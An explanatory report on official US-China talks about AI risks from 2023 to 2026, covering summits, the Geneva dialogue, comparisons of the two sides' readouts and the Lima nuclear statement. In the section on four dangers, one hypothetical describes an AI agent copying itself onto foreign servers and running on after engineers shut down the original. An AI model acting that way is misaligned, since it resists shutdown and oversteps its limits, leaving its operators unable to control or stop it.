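# US-China government talks on AI risks under Biden and Trump

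## What the talks are about and how they are conducted

The governments of the United States and China have held official talks about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, with long interruptions. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed the subject at a summit in Woodside, California, and delegations from both governments met in Geneva six months later. The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and in September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a line of communication for AI-related incidents.

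The two countries are also rivals in AI. Their companies build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and each government wants its own companies to lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent headed the American side in the talks of September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech that November that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he told his audience to have no illusions about the differences that would remain.

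### Four dangers

Four dangers recur in the two governments' statements. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the closing text of an AI safety summit in Britain. In it, the participating governments singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology and also mentioned unintended problems of control. A year later Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

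The risk of nuclear escalation is that an AI system's error or rushed judgment pushes a state towards using nuclear weapons. For example, military software that sorts radar and satellite data might mistake a weather rocket for a missile. Officers who have learned to trust the software would then have minutes to decide whether to fire at a country that has not attacked. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, argues that the growth of China's arsenal makes the issue more pressing. It cites an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 for the United States.

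In a cyberattack, AI can do the slow, expert work of finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call that announcement the turning point in the effort to restart the talks. A criminal gang with a comparable model could look for a way into the systems that keep a hospital running. Hospitals in Chicago and Shanghai may well use some of the same software, so attackers could use a flaw found in one city to break into hospitals in the other.

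The fear about biological weapons is that an AI model will give a person with modest laboratory skills help that once required a specialist, for instance in making a virus more contagious. An outbreak started this way would cross borders. On this risk, the two governments have a common opponent in non-state actors, which are people or groups, such as terrorist organisations, that do not act for any government.

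Loss of human control means that an AI system keeps doing something its operators did not intend and cannot stop. For example, a company testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, might find that the agent has copied itself onto rented servers abroad and that the copy is still working after engineers have shut down the original. Chinese and American officials use similar words about this danger. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, and Bessent has spoken of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", but neither phrase specifies which decisions a human must make.

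MacCarthy and Schonander, who write for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would also put the unreliability of AI models on the agenda. A model that produces defective code or a confident but wrong recommendation could do catastrophic damage to a power grid or water system, even with no attacker involved and the model still under human control.

Much of the exposure comes from the way companies distribute models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it, and the developer can't see what users do with it or keep its safeguards in place. MacCarthy and Schonander say that almost all Chinese models are open-weight. A safety decision in Hangzhou can therefore affect a bank in Ohio, and the same is true in reverse for any American model that is published or stolen. Accidents can also be hard to tell from attacks. If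 an American AI agent damaged a Chinese network by mistake, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether someone had sent it deliberately.

### The channels

The presidents can commit their governments to a principle and order their officials to start talking, as Biden and Xi did at Woodside, but they have too little time together to work out details such as a testing procedure for AI models. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they also had trade, Iran and farm exports to discuss.

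That work is the job of an intergovernmental dialogue, in which delegations appointed by the two governments discuss a set subject. Delegates can compare methods, agree on definitions and draft texts for their superiors, but they cannot go beyond their instructions. The talks also depend a good deal on who the delegates are. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

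Analysts disagree about what such a dialogue should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control, but he thinks the two governments could define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both views, think even Triolo asks too much for the next phase. They propose that experts from each side explain how their country tests models and reduces risks, without trading concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, calls this approach "parallel". Each government has less need to inspect the other because it has given nothing up in return for the other's promise, but nothing obliges either to continue the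 practice once it stops finding it useful.

AI has also come up in trade talks. On 20 September 2026 Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Officials of this rank have direct access to their presidents, which makes the channel useful for preparing a summit. But they are not specialists in testing models, and because they are also negotiating tariffs, it is tempting to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against such trades, for example allowing China more powerful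 chips in return for limits on its open models.

The two governments also discuss AI in multilateral meetings. RSIS lists the Bletchley summit, a summit at The Hague on responsible military AI, and the long United Nations discussions on autonomous weapons, which had produced eleven guiding principles by 2019. China and the United States supported these efforts, and the texts give them some shared vocabulary. When RSIS published its commentary in May 2024, none had brought a legally binding agreement meaningfully closer. Membership can also be a problem, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024 to share research on testing advanced systems, did not include China.

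Unofficial dialogue takes place among scholars, former officials or companies. Diplomats call it Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials attend in a private capacity. Participants can test ideas that no government is ready to endorse, and can explain to each other how a laboratory or ministry works in practice, but they cannot commit anyone to anything.

### How firm is an agreement?

News reports of these contacts use the word "agreed" freely, and it covers very different things. It helps to sort them by firmness, from the weakest to the strongest:

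1. A topic raised. A government reports that AI came up and says little more, as in Xinhua's sentence on New York.
2. A statement by one side. One government announces an agreement that the other has not confirmed. On 20 November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains Xi's general call for human control of AI and nothing on military decisions.
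3. Matching statements in two readouts. Each government publishes its own summary, and the same commitment appears in both.
4. A joint text. The governments approve a single wording. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued one on nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).
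5. A binding agreement with verification. The parties accept a legal obligation and a means of checking on each other. The New START treaty of 2010 between the United States and Russia, for instance, provided for up to eighteen inspections a year of nuclear bases and facilities on each side.

Washington and Beijing have no agreement of the last kind on AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding about military decisions will work. His headline overstates the understanding by presenting it as settled between the two leaders, when only the American side has announced it.

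A government may still honor a commitment made in a weak form. MacCarthy and Schonander make this point about the 2024 nuclear statement, which they do not count as a formal agreement. They say the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it, since each already had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The scale measures what a government has promised and to whom, not whether it keeps the promise. For most of what the two sides have said about AI, outsiders cannot check whether they keep their word.

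### Reading two readouts

A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting. Each side writes for its own public and leaves out what it would rather not discuss, so it is useful to compare the two readouts claim by claim. The announcements that followed Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 are a good example because their sentences on AI are short and nearly identical. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

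The White House and China's State Council both announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026, which would have allowed October, while the State Council wrote "in" November. The two announcements also use different names for the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's new term for what is commonly called AI. The term doesn't imply any particular level of capability.

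The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese texts kept using "AI". Only the US side has therefore claimed an agreement on the name, although Beijing confirmed two other commitments from the same American fact sheet.

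The two texts share some gaps. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The two governments can use the same words and mean different things. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, both spoke of "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) shows that the Chinese side attached to the phrase a demand for respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan, while the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. The two governments could also mean different things by "human control".

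### Official contacts, November 2023 to November 2026

The table lists the meetings between the two presidents and the main lower-level official talks that covered AI. It includes the 2025 Busan meeting because the presidents met there, although it did not open a dialogue on AI. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) still described the talks planned for that autumn as the first of their kind under Trump.

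| Date | Place | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Presidents (Biden and Xi) |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Delegations of mid-level officials |
| 27–28 August 2024 | Beijing | US national security adviser and Chinese foreign minister |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Presidents (Biden and Xi) |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Presidents (Trump and Xi) |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Presidents (Trump and Xi) |
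| 20 September 2026 | New York | US treasury secretary and Chinese vice-premier |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Presidents (Trump and Xi) |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Presidents (Trump and Xi) |

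## The first official talks, from the Woodside summit to Geneva (2023 to May 2024)

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Semafor he had heard that American diplomats approached China more than once before 2023 about talks on military AI, and came away thinking the Chinese side was not seriously engaging (*U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*, 2023). In November 2023, China agreed to official talks on the risks of AI in general. The two delegations met once, for a day in Geneva, and by most accounts they had come to discuss different things.

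### Why each government agreed to talk

For most of 2023, the Biden administration sought support for international norms on military AI, while China stayed out. In February, the State Department published a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. By the time of the Woodside summit, 45 other countries had endorsed it, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023).

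The first version of the declaration repeated a promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. American diplomats removed the promise when they found that it might keep other states from signing. If they wanted a similar promise from China, they would have to ask for it directly. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House was interested in doing so.

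Biden gave a more general reason at Woodside. He told reporters that the two countries would go on competing but had to keep the competition from turning into "conflict or accidental conflict", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). He announced the AI talks alongside the return of direct military contacts, which he defended on the same ground, saying that misunderstandings lead to accidents.

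Outsiders have to infer Beijing's reasons for taking part. One is probably that it wanted to help write the rules for AI. China had issued detailed regulations on generative AI in July 2023, and Tong Zhao, also of the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that China's diplomacy was still focused on counterbalancing American efforts to set standards for AI, especially military AI. He added that China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it regards the word as politically loaded. In bilateral talks, China could discuss AI with the United States as an equal, without having to sign an American text.

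Another reason was the American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. The day before the summit, Bishop (2023) wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, that he had heard of a possible AI working group and that Beijing also wanted to use it to complain about technology controls.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believes there was real concern as well. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed in private to understand that the technology required some form of cooperation, though they felt much less urgency than the Americans. This is his interpretation of their views, given more than two years later. His account is compatible with Bishop's report, since a government can worry about a technology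 and also want better access to the chips that run it.

### Bletchley and Woodside

China had already shown that it would discuss AI risks in multilateral talks. Two weeks before Woodside, it signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States and some two dozen other participants in the British summit. A senior American official later told reporters that diplomats from both countries had helped negotiate the outcome, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024).

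The declaration is not binding, and the United States and China made no promises to each other at Bletchley. But China had signed a text about many of the dangers that American officials wanted to discuss.

In March 2024, China joined more than 120 countries in sponsoring a non-binding resolution on AI that the United States had introduced in the UN General Assembly (South China Morning Post, 2024). An American official said his side had "negotiated very hard" with China over the wording. China was evidently willing to sign broad texts on civilian AI in forums where nearly everyone else was signing too, but it still refused to endorse the Political Declaration on military AI.

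Four days before the Woodside summit, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, raised hopes of a much bigger agreement. Citing two unnamed sources, it reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. Other outlets repeated the story, and Business Insider described the pledge as a deal that the two men were "set to sign".

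Biden and Xi signed no pledge on AI in weapons at the Woodside summit. Neither government's readout mentions the subject, and Biden did not announce one at his press conference.

Matt Murray, a State Department official, had said before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI, and Bishop had written that he would be "shocked" by a pledge. Mark MacCarthy of Brookings pointed out to Semafor that both countries had long had autonomous drones and were unlikely to give them up just because AI now ran them. He thought an agreement on nuclear systems was more likely.

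The effect of a ban on autonomous weapons would also have depended heavily on how they were defined. China tends to count only weapons that operate with no human oversight and that nobody can switch off after launch. Breaking Defense noted that a ban using that definition would not cover the vast majority of the autonomous systems that any military might want to build. Biden and Xi did make a statement on the nuclear half of the prediction a year later in Lima, but it was narrower than predicted.

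The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers the summit's result on AI in one sentence. Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and make the technology safer.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), states that the presidents agreed to "promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI".

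Both governments had therefore committed to official talks, but they described the talks differently. The American sentence is about risk and safety, while the Chinese readout doesn't mention the risks of AI. In the readout, Xi lists AI among the two countries' common interests and names it, next to science and technology, as a field for cooperation. The ministry also reports that Biden was ready to strengthen cooperation on AI, which the American text doesn't mention.

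The two documents already show the dispute over chips. Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". In the American version, Biden replied that the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technology from being used to undermine its security.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and Wang appeared convinced at Woodside of the need for an emergency channel, a "red phone for AI", but neither government's readout mentions one.

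### Preparing for Geneva

It took six months to arrange the talks. Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok in January 2024, and Sullivan said afterwards that the dialogue might begin within a few months (*China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*, South China Morning Post). In April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing to hold the first formal talks (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Reuters).

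On the Friday before the meeting, senior American officials tried to lower expectations in a telephone briefing for reporters. They said the two sides would exchange views on the technical risks of AI but would not work towards any particular result. "We're not looking to develop a joint statement," one of them said, according to Breaking Defense. Each side would explain its domestic policies and its view of international governance. According to the South China Morning Post's *US and China set for first high-level talks on artificial intelligence*, the delegations would also discuss how their countries define "risk" and "safety". Two governments can hardly compare their risk assessments if they mean different things by "risk".

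The officials were vaguer about specific dangers. Asked whether the two powers would discuss keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, one said he would not prejudge the matter, although the State Department had publicly pressed China and Russia to match the American declaration on human control of nuclear weapons. The agenda included military and national security uses of AI, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), but did not specifically include election interference.

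The officials ruled out joint research or any other technical collaboration with China, and said that American "technology protection policies", which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation". They had reason to take this position. The administration was still tightening the controls, members of Congress had just proposed extending them to AI systems themselves, and nobody in the White House wanted to appear to be trading access to chips for talks.

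But the Chinese readout of Woodside had also emphasised technical cooperation and relief from the controls, so the Americans had publicly ruled out much of what China had a practical interest in discussing four days before the talks began.

### The meeting of 14 May 2024

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology at the National Security Council, the president's foreign and security policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

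Each government published a list of the agencies that took part, and the lists match. Chhabra and Center brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce. With Yang came officials from five other bodies:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
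- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

Neither list includes a defence ministry. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2024).

The next day both governments published short summaries. The White House released its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry posted its summary on social media, and the Chinese government's website carries an English version from CGTN, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

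| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, AI's role in economic and social development |
| Principles | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries are to enjoy its benefits | AI must put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair |
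| International rules | Continue building a global consensus on safe AI | The United Nations should be the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US "restrictions and repression" in the field of AI |
| What follows | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Both sides reaffirmed the consensus reached by the two presidents |

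Both governments reported that the delegations told each other how they saw the risks of AI and what they were doing about them. The two accounts have little else in common, and each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. Neither account names a danger on which the delegations agreed or gives a date for another meeting, although the title of the Chinese account describes this one as the first of a series.

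The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. The Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) mentions as background China's vast surveillance system and some American lawmakers' worries about political deepfakes. At the briefing before the talks, an American official had said that China's rapid use of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. None of this establishes which cases Chhabra and Center raised, and the words "including by" could also cover others whom the White House did not name.

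China's complaint is easier to identify. The phrase in the Chinese text, which Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reprints, has come into English as restrictions and "repression", "pressure" or "suppression", depending on the translator. In every version it refers to measures such as the export controls on AI chips. (The Department of Commerce, which administers those controls, had officials in the room.)

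China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance partly to keep American companies and the American government from making the decisions, according to China-US Focus in *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). This position also appeals to developing countries that have no leading AI companies. American officials worked with China in UN bodies but put most of their effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

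### What people have said since

Two years later, four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. They said the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

The newspaper does not give the four people's nationality, though they tell the American side of the story. The "high hopes" seem inconsistent with the previous Friday's briefing, unless the officials privately hoped for more than they told the press. The Chinese position, if reported accurately, is also a little surprising, because only six months earlier the same government had signed a declaration in Britain that mentioned problems of control.

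Other Americans describe the same mismatch between technical experts and diplomats that MacCarthy and Schonander describe. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese diplomats complained about the chip controls. He does not say that he was in Geneva. Singer (2026) gives a similar but more even-handed account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, writing that the two sides had expected to have different conversations.

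The Chinese government itself announced that its delegation had protested against the restrictions, so that part of the account does not depend on American recollections.

Besides Yang's foreign ministry, the Chinese delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, so the talks were not simply between American experts and Chinese diplomats. The officials from these other agencies may have been generalists, or may have said little, but one would expect their agencies to send people who know about AI. On the American side, Chhabra was a policy official who, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, had led the development of US policy on export controls, so Yang's delegation could raise any complaints about chips directly with him.

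Several other claims about the day are less well supported. For example, China-US Focus wrote a month later that the Chinese delegates proposed considering joint AI research and development projects. Such a proposal would fit the Chinese readout of Woodside, but the Americans had already ruled out joint projects, and neither government has mentioned the proposal in its summary.

Bloomberg reported that both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. This detail is also missing from the two summaries, but it is plausible given how hard the State Department had been pressing the point. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military AI. Military uses were on the American agenda, but neither government's account suggests that they dominated the talks, and neither side listed defence officials among its delegates.

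Americans also disagree about why the Chinese delegates reacted as they did. Sullivan thinks the delegates meant what they said. In his view, China's leaders were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, so they found talk of losing control of it abstract. He adds that they tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

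Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in such systems, or as ignorant of their risks, as it claims to be. As evidence, he says that the heads of leading Chinese AI laboratories complain openly about their lack of computing power, and that some fear they will never catch up with the Americans.

If Sullivan is right, better evidence of the danger might change Chinese minds, but evidence alone would have less effect if Remler is right that the indifference was at least partly a negotiating position. Remler's evidence, however, is about what company executives were saying around 2026, an uncertain guide to what officials from six Chinese agencies believed in May 2024.

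Chinese commentators blamed American policy. In Xu and Yang's China Daily article *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024), Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who was not speaking as a participant, said the dialogue helped each side explain its security concerns and development goals and so reduced misjudgment. He thought American "suppression and containment" had made the dialogue harder. The experts quoted in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), from the state-run Global Times, also welcomed the meeting and called on the United States to abandon its technological protectionism. These commentators treated the controls as part of the problem the dialogue was supposed to address, whereas the American officials regarded them as a separate subject.

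### Was the meeting empty?

Right after the talks, Geopolitechs described the result as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome." Singer wrote in 2026 that the talks had failed to deliver meaningful progress. Sullivan concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that they produced no significant results.

The usual reply is that nobody had promised concrete results. Jason Glassberg, a security consultant quoted in the Star Tribune's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, expected a get-to-know-you meeting with few of them. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies in Washington thought that opening a channel was "ground enough" to call the talks constructive. RSIS similarly held that the two governments had set low expectations and that meeting at all while relations were so tense created a precedent for later talks.

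That reply is enough to answer the complaint that there was no agreement. It doesn't fully defend the meeting, because the Americans' purpose was to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, and it is questionable whether the two sides did so.

The exchange seems to have taken place in part. Both governments said they had explained their views of the risks and their policies for managing them. Sullivan says that the two sides also identified "critical areas of risk that required further work". He doesn't list the areas, and the Chinese summary has no equivalent, so his account is the only source for this claim. It appears that one delegation presented its concerns about the most extreme dangers and the other doubted that these were worth discussing.

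Even that was useful, because a government that fears losing control of an AI system needs to know whether its main rival shares the fear, and seven hours of talks are a better guide than a signed declaration. Yang's delegation learned that the Americans would not discuss loosening the chip controls in this forum. Neither discovery made anyone safer in May 2024, but a second meeting could have built on them, for instance by starting with dangers that the Chinese side found less abstract.

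In June Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, expressed interest in continuing the dialogue, and China-US Focus suggested that the two governments could compare how they align advanced AI systems with human values.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, said at the time that the real test of the Geneva talks would be whether they continued. The delegations did not meet again while Biden was in office, and what progress there was on AI over the following months came from Sullivan, Wang and the two presidents.

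## The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the end of the Biden talks (June 2024 to January 2025)

The Geneva delegations parted without announcing a date for another meeting, and the Biden administration left office eight months later without holding one. The two governments did return to one of the dangers when Biden met Xi in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Both sides announced afterwards that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

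### The missing second round

In late August 2024 Jake Sullivan made his first trip to China as national security adviser. He spent 14 hours in meetings with Wang Yi, Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces.

The Chinese government reported a firmer result on AI than the American government did. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides agreed to hold a second round of governmental talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) lists AI safety and risk among the subjects on which the two men discussed "progress and next steps", but does not mention a second round. The following day, Sullivan said only that the two sides were working towards one,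 according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024).

The phrase "at an appropriate time" set no date. The Chinese ministry listed the AI talks alongside a video call between regional military commanders, which took place on 10 September, less than two weeks after Sullivan left Beijing.

AI may not have been a high priority for the Americans either. At the press conference, a Chinese journalist asked Sullivan what he hoped to achieve before the administration left office in January. He named further progress against drug trafficking and deeper military contacts, which he wanted to hand on to Biden's successor. He mentioned "other issues as well" without naming AI.

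CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024) describes an unofficial video conference on 7 August between scholars, former officials and business people, including Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. The participants did not represent their governments, so this was not the missing round of government talks, though the two are easy to confuse.

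Neither government has publicly explained why the official round never took place. Seth Center, who co-led the American delegation in Geneva, blames China's approach to the talks. He says in WVIA's radio interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese officials were courteous and professional but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and chose not to take the risks seriously. Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times a milder explanation, that Xi and Wang saw the talks as a longer-term process.

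If Sullivan is right, Beijing had little reason to hurry. Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race in July, so a new president would take over in January whoever won. The Americans had also refused to negotiate over chip controls, the subject China cared about most. In August, Wang again called for an end to the "suppression" of Chinese technology, and Sullivan again defended the controls. These reasons are plausible, but they are either one side's account or inferred from the circumstances. Neither government has said that the other rejected a date it had proposed.

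### Support at the United Nations, refusal in Seoul

The two governments supported each other more readily on civilian AI. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN General Assembly that called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The United States in turn co-sponsored a Chinese resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, on helping developing countries acquire the skills, equipment and access they need to use AI. Neither resolution is binding or covers military uses.

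In September 2024, South Korea hosted an international summit in Seoul on the responsible use of military AI, a successor to the 2023 summit at The Hague. About 60 countries endorsed its non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which called for, among other things, human control over actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint, although it had supported the more general text at The Hague.

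China may have refused for reasons unrelated to human control of nuclear weapons. The blueprint covered many other military uses of AI, and China was already wary of texts on "responsible" military AI that the United States and its allies had shaped. Still, two months before Lima, China had declined a public opportunity to endorse human control of nuclear weapons.

### What the two governments announced in Lima

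Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific Rim economies and eleven days after Trump won the American election. They spent part of the meeting on Taiwan, Ukraine, North Korea and trade. The White House reported that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the Chinese readout, they "stressed" the same need. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both readouts.

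The English texts are identical apart from the verb, so officials had almost certainly agreed on the wording in advance. A reporter raised this with Sullivan after the meeting, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not dispute it and replied that there had been no such agreement at Woodside but there was one now.

The American and Chinese readouts differ more in the sentences around the statement. In the American readout, the leaders also affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and call for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI. The main Chinese readout leaves out both points and mentions only international cooperation and the promotion of AI for good. Both points do appear in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the next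 day. China therefore confirmed the White House's account, though it put the passages on risk in the less prominent of its two texts.

Neither version of the nuclear sentence contains the words "artificial intelligence", and the wording would also rule out a launch by a simple automatic trigger. However, the sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, and Sullivan presented it as a statement on AI and nuclear doctrine.

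The commitment consists of matching statements in separate readouts. The presidents signed nothing, and the commitment creates no obligation under international law. Sullivan told reporters that the White House would describe it "as an agreement", although its readout contains only the softer phrase "affirmed the need". He later said on PBS that the two countries had agreed to it "as a matter of policy", and either government can change its policy without asking the other.

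The statement doesn't specify what counts as control, when the decision to use nuclear weapons begins, or which human must make it. It also provides no way for either government to check whether the other is complying.

Verification would be very difficult even if both governments wanted it. Sullivan points out in his article for Asialink that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but that it is harder to count algorithms and work out what they can do. A program that recommends a launch to an officer may look much like one that can send the order itself, and engineers could turn one into the other with an update after an inspection. Neither military would want to show its rival the software in its command posts, because the rival might learn how to disable it.

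### Where the wording came from

The American position goes back to 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The same wording appeared in the first version of the American declaration on military AI, before diplomats removed it, and in the Seoul blueprint.

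Washington had already promised on its own to keep humans in control of "informing and executing" a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Officers and machines inform the decision by reporting an attack, and other people execute it by passing on the order and launching the weapons. The Lima statement has neither word, so Xi endorsed human control only over the decision itself.

Sullivan says China had been reluctant because its officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risks. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be openly disagreeing with Russia if it agreed to that language with the United States.

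China's general approach to nuclear diplomacy probably played a part too. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first and wants the other nuclear powers to promise the same. From that point of view, an American proposal about whether a human or a machine gives the order does not address the more important question of whether the United States would strike first. China is also reluctant to discuss its procedures because it has a smaller arsenal and has traditionally relied on secrecy to protect it. In July 2024 it suspended separate talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks were still suspended four months later, when the presidents made their statement about nuclear weapons as part of their discussion of AI.

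When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether China's position had changed since Seoul, he said he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. The texts suggest that both sides had changed their positions. China accepted a public statement with the United States alone, and the United States accepted a shorter commitment than the one it had been promoting.

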